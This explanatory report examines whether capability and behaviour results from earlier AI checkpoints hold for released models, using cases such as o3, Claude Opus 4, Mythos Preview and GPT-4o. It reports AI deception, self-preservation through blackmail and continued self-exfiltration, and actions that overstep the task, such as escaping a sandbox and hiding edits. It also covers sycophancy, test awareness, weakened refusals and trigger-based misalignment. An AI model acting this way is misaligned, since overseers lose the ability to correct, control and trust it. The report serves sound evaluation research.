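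*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* shows how hard it can be to tell a real improvement from chance. Under the baseline method, the score of its 4-billion-parameter model rose from 59.0% at step 140 to 66.5% at step 230. Repeated evaluations of these two checkpoints had standard deviations of 5.6 and 4.2 points, so a gap of 7.5 points between two single runs could easily be luck. The 32-billion-parameter model gained only 5.8 points, but that gain was almost certainly real because its standard deviations were just 0.5 and 0.6 points.

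When a developer uses test scores to choose a checkpoint, random noise biases the chosen checkpoint's score upward. The GitHub Copilot team tested a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 important cases and, late in training, looked more closely at the steps around any that did well. It then put the promising ones through larger tests and experiments with users. This is a sensible way to find a good model without running every test on every checkpoint, but the best score on the small test will, on average, be too high. If the scores of ten equally good checkpoints vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above the true level. Verma similarly found that the ranking from a 36-sample test changed when the test grew to 500 samples.

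Reporting the highest score from any checkpoint, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, tends to overstate a model's capability slightly, which is the safer error in a dangerous-capability test. Averaging across checkpoints, which Heineman and colleagues recommend for making predictions during development, gives a less noisy figure, but users receive one particular version, which may be more capable than the average.

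### What more questions cannot fix

Adding questions reduces *n* but does not affect *d*, *e* or *s*. If the developer in the invented example had used 2,000 tasks and the checkpoint had again solved 26%, the confidence interval would have narrowed to between 24% and 28%. Later training would still have raised the score to 37%, so the larger test would have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

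Adding questions to a test may not remove all of the noise between checkpoints. It averages out errors that occur independently on each question, but, as Wang points out, randomness in training can affect many questions at once. For example, if one checkpoint happens to format its answers badly, it will lose points throughout a test of any length.

The developer needs a paired re-test to measure the other three terms. This is more precise than comparing two percentages because hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When comparing percentages from one run each, the gap between a typical pair of models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

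In the invented example, the released model scored 11 points higher than the checkpoint. The standard error of that difference is 4.6 points if the developer compares only the percentages. If it compares the results task by task and finds that 22 tasks went from failure to success and none went the other way, the standard error is 2.2 points. The re-test gives the sum of *d*, *e* and *s*, but not their separate sizes. To find those, the developer has to change one thing at a time, for instance by running the released weights with the checkpoint's settings and then checking how many of the newly solved tasks had failed before because of formatting errors.

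### Stable averages can hide changes

Two versions of a model can have the same average score but succeed at different tasks. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after extra training in reasoning. One of them, Still-1.5B, scored 48.3% before and 48.4% after on OlympiadBench, a test of competition problems. But 8.6% of the problems went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right, so the result changed on about one problem in six.

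Li and colleagues also followed individual problems through eight checkpoints of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, during reinforcement learning. The final checkpoint solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, but at least one of the eight checkpoints solved 58.7%. Li and colleagues had each model always choose the most likely word, so random word choice doesn't explain the difference.

Guessing explains some similar results. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the same model answered 33.8% of questions correctly at the end of training and 74.7% correctly at least once during it. That gap overstates how much knowledge the model lost, because a model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many answers would flip by luck. If two versions both score 70%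 on four-option questions, about 10% of the first version's answers are probably lucky guesses, and 30% of those should be wrong the next time. So 3% of all questions would go from right to wrong by chance. Guessing matters much less in hacking tests, where a model is very unlikely to guess the right flag.

*Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) reports a further example in models that write code for designing computer chips. Success rates differed markedly between two checkpoints on nearly 15% of the problems in one benchmark, with as many problems improving as getting worse. The variation persisted late in training, when each step changed the weights very little. When a checkpoint did worse on a problem, its answers were generally on the right track but contained small mistakes. Such a failure is weak evidence that the next checkpoint will fail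 too.

For dangerous capabilities, which tasks a model got better or worse at can matter a great deal. Harmon and colleagues argue that forgetting one fact doesn't cancel out learning another, and the same applies to the steps in making a weapon. Suppose a checkpoint can do every step except one, and the released model has learned that step but become worse at some easy questions whose answers anyone could look up. Its average score might be the same or lower, though it would be much more useful to an attacker.

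## Do capability scores from earlier checkpoints match the released model?

Scores from earlier checkpoints often don't match the released model's, and the later version isn't always stronger. Developers rarely publish scores for both versions on the same test, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases. The best documented is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A preview version solved 76% of a set of puzzles in December 2024, while the version released to customers four months later solved 53% at the highest setting that produced a valid score.

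### Different checkpoints did best in different fields

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cybersecurity or autonomy. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reports it again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

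If the pattern is real, the last checkpoint may not be the most capable in every field. A developer that tests only its release candidate could then miss an ability that an earlier checkpoint had. The released model may still have that ability in a weaker form, and a user might recover it with better prompts or a little extra training.

Anthropic gives no figures for this finding, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were. For each automated biology test of Opus 4.6, and later of Opus 5, it reports only the highest score any checkpoint reached.

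Chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose five checkpoints are equally capable in three fields, and random noise decides which of them scores highest in each. The same checkpoint would come first in all three only 1 time in 25. Anthropic reduced the noise in its tests of Opus 4.6 by running each checkpoint several times on agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. Without the scores, it is hard to say how much noise remained.

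There is better evidence that progress can be uneven when one looks at successive models. Anthropic gives these scores for three of them:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, influenza (best of 5 attempts) | 0.89 | 0.845 | 0.79 |
| Long virology task, SARS-CoV (best of 5 attempts) | 0.88 | 0.912 | 0.90 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.397 | 0.477 | 0.483 |
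| Creative biology questions | 0.488 | 0.524 | 0.603 |

Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, yet the model scored 10 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on the influenza task. A later checkpoint of the same model can likewise score lower than an earlier one on a single test, so such a drop is weak evidence that the model has become less capable in the field as a whole.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

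ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and keeps some puzzles private so that developers can't train on them. ARC Prize tested o3 twice, first as a preview and then after its release on April 16, 2025.

The preview's results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the released model's in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). These are the scores on the 100 "semi-private" puzzles:

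| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

The smallest gap between two valid scores is about 23 points, and the largest is about 47. With 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain even the smallest gap. Missing answers explain some of it. At medium effort the released model answered only 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if the model had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still 16 points below the preview's lower result.

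The high setting might have closed the gap. The released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at that setting and got about 30 of them (82%) right. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed all the rest, to 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished first tended to be easier, so it expected accuracy to fall as more answers came in. Both of the preview's scores fall within that range, so the released model might have matched at least the lower one, given enough time.

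The released o3 was also a different model from the preview, with different weights, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize. It could process images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses, and gave it less computing power when running than the preview had in December. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

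#### How much was due to computing power?

The preview's two scores give one estimate of how much extra computing power raises a score. The preview scored 12 points higher with 172 times as much computing power. It used about 56,000 tokens (pieces of text) per sample in both tests, so the extra computing power mainly gave it more tries rather than longer ones. At that rate, a 23-point gap would correspond to a roughly 20,000-fold difference in computing power. That can't be right, because the preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the test with less computing power, and a 20,000th of that is 17 tokens.

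The released model's scores suggest a very different rate. Going from low to medium effort also raised its score by 12 points. ARC Prize reports that medium effort cost about twice as much as low effort on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. If the ratio was similar on ARC-AGI-1, two more doublings could have closed the whole gap.

The estimates differ so much partly because the two versions used the extra computing power differently. The preview was already solving most of the puzzles and used it to generate more samples, while the released model was at first solving fewer than half and used it to reason for longer. Computing power could therefore explain most of the gap or only a small part of it. Finding out would have required running both versions with the same budget.

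The effect of the training puzzles is just as uncertain. ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without that training. The private puzzles differed from the public ones, so the preview could not simply have memorised the answers, but practice with the format and similar rules may have helped it.

The preview's scores were too high as a prediction of what customers would get, but OpenAI did have a system in December that could solve 88% of the puzzles, at a cost that ARC Prize later put at $4,560 per puzzle. This matters for safety because someone who tested only the released model at its ordinary settings would have underestimated what existed inside the company.

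### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI tested the released model itself and found a score closer to 10%, which it published on April 18, 2025.

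OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that one was at or below 10% and the other at or above 25%. The released model's score is close to the lower one. The preview and the released model may therefore have performed about equally well under ordinary conditions, and most of the apparent large drop between preview and release may have come from whatever OpenAI did to get the higher score.

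Epoch AI did not run OpenAI's tests and doesn't know exactly what they involved. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why Epoch AI's results differ from OpenAI's: OpenAI's use of a more powerful scaffold, its use of more computing power to run the model, and the different sets of problems. OpenAI used a version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Suppose, generously, that Epoch AI kept the 180 older problems when it enlarged the set, that all 29 correct answers were among them, and that the released model would also have solved all ten problems that Epoch AI had made public and left out of its test. The model would then have solved 39 of 180, or 22%, which is still below OpenAI's figure.

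A similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, suggests that the test set-up greatly affects scores. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own scaffold. This gap is larger than the one for o3, and none of the reasons Epoch AI suggested involved a change to the model.

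Glazer also read the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. This supports the idea that extra computing power was important. He was fairly sure the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

All of these scores come from an early edition of FrontierMath that contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting most of those problems and removing a few. If both versions of a model take the same test, faulty problems affect both, but here the tests were different, so the errors make the comparison more uncertain.

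o3's FrontierMath results are therefore better evidence about the effect of elicitation than about changes between versions. On ARC-AGI-1, the model itself also changed, but it is not known by how much.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A score can also come from a different variant of the released model rather than an earlier checkpoint. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That rating put Maverick in second place, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

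Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

Voters also respond to tone, length and formatting, which a developer can change without adding any dangerous capability, so the drop in rank doesn't mean that the released model knew much less or was much worse at solving problems. The case is relevant here because the developer chose which version to enter, and that choice had a large effect on the result. A company benefits from entering its highest-scoring version in a popularity contest, but it has the opposite incentive in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can save it the cost of extra safeguards. The Maverick case isn't evidence that any company has acted on that incentive, but it is a reason to ask how a developer chose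 the version it tested.

### Forecasting a later score

A developer could try to predict how a checkpoint's score will change with further training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted a model's success rate during training to an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at a ceiling. In a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, the scores in the second half closely followed the curve fitted to the first half. When they repeated a smaller run three times, their estimates suggested an error of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling.

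An error of 2 points would be small enough for many decisions. If a developer forecast a final score of 30% and its threshold was 35%, it could be fairly confident that the model would stay below the threshold.

But these forecasts were for mathematics problems similar to those used in training, and the training method stayed the same throughout. The developer of a commercial model may switch to different training data near the end, for instance to improve instruction following. The curve from the earlier training doesn't reflect that change, so the final score could be well above the forecast.

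Noise in scores between neighbouring checkpoints also limits forecast accuracy, because a fitted curve predicts their average score, not the score of the released version.

Forecasts may be most useful as a warning. If a score is still climbing when the developer tests the model, the released version will probably score higher, and the curve of scores across checkpoints can give a rough estimate of how much higher. A flat curve is weak evidence that the score won't rise, because a change in training or elicitation could make it climb again.

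### Few comparisons involve dangerous capabilities

ARC-AGI-1, FrontierMath and LMArena do not test for dangerous capabilities. Differences between an earlier version and the released model matter most on tests that do, but public comparisons on those tests are very rare. OpenAI said that its earlier results for o1 still applied, but it did not publish the released model's scores on the same tests.

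For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran expert red teaming and uplift trials on a helpful-only version made from an earlier checkpoint, because these take longer than automated tests. Anthropic says that comparing results on automated tests made it confident that this checkpoint's dangerous capabilities were comparable to the released model's, but it does not give the two sets of scores alongside that claim.

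Similar scores across versions are more convincing if the automated tests could have revealed a difference. Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 on the SARS-CoV task, which left little room for a better version to score much higher. It scored 0.483 on the virology questions with images and 0.603 on the creative biology questions, which left more room. Similar scores on those two tests would be good evidence that the versions had similar knowledge, though people might still find one of them more helpful over several days of work.

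In one of the trials, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used the earlier Opus 4.6 checkpoint made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so this result does not show that the checkpoint was weaker.

Anthropic considers the trial unable to help rule out a more dangerous capability if it finds fewer than 1.8 critical errors. To fall below that threshold, the released model would have had to eliminate almost three quarters of the remaining errors. A moderate difference between the two versions, even one the automated tests had missed, would therefore not have changed the trial's conclusion.

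Other results were much closer to the threshold. On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, just above Anthropic's rule-out level of 0.6. A checkpoint that scored 1.3 points lower would have fallen below it. The same small difference between checkpoints can therefore change the conclusion of one test without affecting that of another.

### When earlier scores are too low or too high

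An earlier score is likely to be too low when the developer keeps training the skill tested, fixes errors in format or tool use, or gives the released model more time to think. Further training added only a few points in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, and the test set-up can matter more. The 21-point gap for o3-mini on FrontierMath suggests that a test with a weak scaffold or a small budget can badly understate what a model can do, even if its weights never change.

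Earlier scores tend to overstate the released model's performance when the tested version has more computing power, was trained on similar tasks, or was tuned for the test. The o3 preview had the first two advantages on ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 23 to 47 points higher than the released model, depending on the settings. On FrontierMath, the gap was about 15 points using OpenAI's higher figure, but there may have been no gap using the lower one.

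Developers can't use any of these figures as a standard correction, such as subtracting 23 points from a preview's score or adding 21 to a checkpoint's, because each gap combines several changes that nobody measured separately. The o3 preview was also further from the released model than a near-final checkpoint normally is, so the usual gap late in post-training may be much smaller.

The known cases probably also make overestimates look more common than they are. When a company announces an impressive score, outsiders can test the released model and notice if it does worse. They usually can't test an old checkpoint, and they rarely have the helpful-only model they would need to measure dangerous capabilities properly. If a checkpoint's score understated how dangerous the released model was, the public might not find out until someone misused it.

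## Do findings about behaviour carry over to the released model?

Findings about a model's behaviour are less likely to carry over to the released version than capability scores, because developers spend much of late post-training trying to change behaviour. A model that can find security flaws in March will probably still be able to in April, but one that deceives testers in March may have stopped by then because its developer trained it to, and it may have developed a different unwanted behaviour.

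### Why behaviour changes more easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and a few more weeks of post-training rarely remove much of it. But a model's propensities can change a lot in a short time, because they can depend on a single dataset or on how heavily the developer weights one reward.

Further training may remove a fault, which makes the earlier finding too pessimistic. It may also introduce a fault that the earlier tests could not have found. Or it may suppress a fault only in situations that resemble the tests, so that a re-test misses it but users still run into it.

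Reporting the worst behaviour seen in any checkpoint would be cautious, just as reporting the highest capability score is. But it wouldn't describe the released model, and it would miss any fault that appeared after the last test.

Anthropic found that some faults became more common and others rarer during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the model's system card, Anthropic took transcripts in which trained versions had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the finished model continue from there. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but it was modestly less likely to deceive people or do something destructive. The size of these differences is uncertain, because the transcripts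 may have made the base model more likely to misbehave. But if training can make one fault more common and another rarer, an improvement on average doesn't show that every fault has become rarer.

### Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early checkpoint. In most of its tests, Apollo used the system prompt to tell the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". It did not run any tests with an ordinary prompt telling the model to be a helpful and honest assistant.

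The checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When Apollo asked about its actions, it sometimes kept up the deception. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, either publicly or internally.

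Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour itself and thought it happened mostly because the checkpoint followed almost any system prompt, however harmful. For instance, when a prompt gave it the role of a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause.

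Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It wrote that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits.

A separate test provides some direct evidence that the fix worked. Anthropic told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early checkpoints almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. If excessive obedience caused most of what Apollo saw, the same fix should have improved Apollo's results too. But Anthropic believed that obedience explained those results "largely but not entirely", and only repeating Apollo's tests could have shown how much deception remained.

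Some related faults did remain in the released model. If Opus 4 believed that it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. Ordinary training hardly penalised this behaviour, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late. In another test, the model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed this scenario to leave the model no other way to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would make such threats in everyday use. But Anthropic found that such extreme acts of self-preservation were more common in the final Opus 4 than in earlier models, which is hard to reconcile with its reassurance about Apollo's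 scenarios.

Apollo's advice was about a version that Anthropic never released, so it doesn't show that releasing Opus 4 was a mistake. The system card also doesn't indicate whether Apollo would have given different advice about the final model.

### Early and final versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. The review found no sign of consistent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, as employees used the model.

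A researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs on the server, including other employees' jobs. Another early version posted a user's internal code on a public website. In one test, the model was told to escape from an isolated computer. It escaped, reported its success to the researcher as instructed, and then published details of its method online without being asked. On rare occasions, early versions also hid what they had done. One found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the edit history.

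Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. The company changed its training several times in response, and describes the final version as "greatly improved" but not entirely free of the problem.

The system card contains more evidence for this than the Opus 4 card did for its fix. Anthropic gave several models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, difficult tasks in a simulated production system where destructive shortcuts were tempting. The final version took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases, the lowest rate of all the models. Anthropic's automated audits also found no case in which the final version took a highly destructive action without fully disclosing it.

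The evidence about cover-ups is weaker because they were so rare. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version. If the true rate were one in a million and training had not changed it, a search through 500,000 transcripts would still find nothing about 61% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in a million, Anthropic would need to find no cover-ups in about three million transcripts, using a monitor that never missed one.

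Outside testers mostly worked with earlier versions of the model. One group gave two checkpoints a transcript in which the model had already begun to undermine AI safety research in small ways, and measured how often it continued. The earlier checkpoint continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behaviour became less common during training but remained more common than in the older models. Neither checkpoint was the released version, so the rate may have changed again before release.

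Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, also got only an earlier version. It found that version much more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, the model turned a competitor into a dependent customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Anthropic wrote that it regretted not giving Andon Labs the final version, which it expected to behave at least modestly better.

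How people use a model also affects how much trouble it causes. On every test that isolated the model's own tendencies, all versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used seemed less risky than Opus 4.6. There were still more incidents, mainly because the model was more capable and employees trusted it with more. If a model is half as likely to misbehave but has ten times as many chances to do so, incidents rise fivefold. A test result could therefore hold exactly for the released model and still poorly predict how often the model causes harm.

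The improvement may not last from one model to the next, either. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour, and reports that the later model still sometimes does reckless or destructive things to complete a task.

### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

The worst behaviour in Opus 4 and Mythos Preview came before the final version, whereas GPT-4o got worse after people were already using it in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

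OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training, one of which used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

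OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had felt that something about the model's behaviour was off. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over these impressions.

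Running the same evaluations on the old and new versions would not have helped much, because a test that doesn't measure sycophancy would not detect an increase in it. The A/B tests may even have been misleading. They measured whether people liked the answers, and a sycophantic model is good at producing answers people like, at least for a while.

OpenAI rolled the update back within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a change that seemed minor in testing could affect many people. OpenAI also promised to expand its evaluations and let more users try new versions before deployment.

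### How further training can weaken refusals

Refusals are particularly easy to weaken. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that training on just ten harmful examples removed most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. The training cost less than $0.20. Training models on ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less.

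Qi, Panda and colleagues later offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse, but if further training makes it more likely to begin with "Sure", the rest of the answer may be as harmful as it would have been without any safety training.

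Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. When they trained a model to write such code only after a trigger phrase, it gave hostile answers only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

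The effects in these experiments are larger than those likely to occur late in a developer's own post-training. The researchers trained on only one kind of data, while a large company normally mixes in safety examples and tests refusals repeatedly. But the Opus 4 checkpoint shows that the risk is real. Anthropic left out a dataset by mistake, and the model helped with requests it would otherwise have refused. If a developer makes a late change to improve a model's programming or tone, an earlier refusal rate is weak evidence about the released version. Refusal tests are mostly automated, so there is little reason not to rerun them.

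### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Awareness can also change during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Such a change can make a later checkpoint look better behaved when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the test runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, and never in the others. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8% if it recognises 2% of the tests, and 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%. The measured rate falls by about a fifth, although the model would behave just as badly in real use as before.

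The effect could be much larger, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behaviour tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. The model showed some such awareness in 7.6% of individual responses, usually without mentioning it, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of real coding sessions. Some of this gap may come from the subject matter, because the coding sessions were less dramatic than the tests.

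Anthropic also tested whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeating its audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately. The model became more willing to help people with harmful requests, while the effect on deception and power-seeking was small. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without the intervention. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better than it was, but not completely different. Since the experiment used an early version, the effect in the final one may be larger or smaller.

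A model's statements about being in a test can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. In a later cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not in one, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the situation more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model says it thought the situation was fake.

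To compare two checkpoints fairly, testers need to measure test awareness in both. Limiting the comparison to scenarios that neither checkpoint recognised as tests would exclude some of the most important ones. Mythos Preview was especially likely to suspect a test when the scenario threatened to shut it down or gave it a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation. Making those scenarios more realistic would be better than leaving them out.

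### Does a fixed fault show that the process works?

The main reason to test checkpoints is to find faults early and fix them. Anthropic found that a checkpoint of Opus 4 was too obedient, discovered a missing dataset as a result, and released a model that was much harder to misuse in this way.

After a developer finds a fault and changes the training, it still needs to run the same test on the final version and publish both results to show that the released model is safe. Ideally, the same outside testers would repeat the test, since they know what worried them the first time. Anthropic made this kind of comparison internally for the sham medical products, but Apollo's tests of Opus 4 and Andon Labs' test of Mythos Preview have no equivalent for the final versions.

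The developer needs new scenarios as well, because a model may learn to pass one test without losing the underlying fault. Early checkpoints of Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if they were in a fictional scenario from one of Anthropic's published experiments, in which a chicken company had supposedly influenced the model's training. About 150,000 transcripts from the experiment were in the pretraining data. Anthropic trained the model on the experiment's own prompts, with answers based on those of an older, unaffected model, and this largely but not completely removed the behaviour. Because the model had been trained on those prompts, a good result on them would have been little evidence that the fault was gone. Nine months later, the system card for Opus 4.6 still had a section on these "continued hallucinations".

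Anthropic says that none of its behaviour assessments of Mythos Preview reused prompts or detailed scenarios from training, apart from its review of training itself. It also took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, and let both models continue from just before that point. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, though how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Such tests are more realistic than invented scenarios and harder for a model to recognise as tests. They are still built from old failures, so a model that avoids repeating those failures but is just as reckless in other situations would look better than it is.

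To catch problems that the checkpoint never had, the developer also has to test the final version and take vague complaints from testers seriously. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had little other evidence of a problem.

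## How do developers apply earlier results to the released model?

A developer can apply test results from a checkpoint to the released model in several ways. It can argue that the two versions are equivalent, report the highest score any checkpoint reached, or point to a stronger model it has already assessed. It can also save its tests for the release candidate, or run some of them on both versions and measure the difference. Developers can combine these methods, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6.

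### Judging the versions equivalent

The method that takes the least work requires no new tests. The developer lists what changed after the checkpoint and judges whether any of those changes could have affected the results. OpenAI did this for o1 when it decided that its earlier results still applied after further training in format and instruction following.

The developer has to assume it knows what each change did. That is reasonable if the change was small and the score was far from the threshold. If a checkpoint solved 5 of 100 hacking tasks and the dangerous level is 50, another week of training in writing style is very unlikely to bring the model to that level. The assumption is much harder to justify if the checkpoint was already close to the threshold, or if the late training taught skills that the test requires.

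Training can also have effects that a developer wouldn't guess from its purpose. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, describe two open models built by Swiss public institutions. They ran the same 37 benchmarks after each stage of post-training. These are some of the results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters:

| Test | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning | After preference training (released) |
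|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related knowledge (WMDP) | 54.6 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Knowledge of cultures (CulturalBench) | 75.6 | 55.3 | 77.1 |
| Refusals of prompts that look harmful but often aren't | 2.9% | 24.7% | 67.6% |

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. It compares the probability the model gives each answer, so refusals don't lower the score. The score rose by only about two points between the first stage and the last, so an early result would have been a good guide to the released model's knowledge of these subjects.

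The tool-use score rose by 12.5 points in the last stage, so an earlier test would have underestimated the released model. Xu and colleagues class that stage as alignment, so a developer might not have expected it to improve tool use. The cultural-knowledge score fell by 20 points and then recovered, so testing only the middle checkpoint would have badly underestimated the released model. Refusals changed most. An argument that two versions are equivalent is therefore more convincing for knowledge than for multi-step hacking, and least convincing for behaviour.

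OpenAI used more general wording in 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the values published at a launch "reflect the versions evaluated at that time", and that later comparisons may use later versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a similar note about comparisons. In these notes, OpenAI makes clear that a score belongs to a particular version, but it doesn't argue, as it did for o1, that one version's results hold for another.

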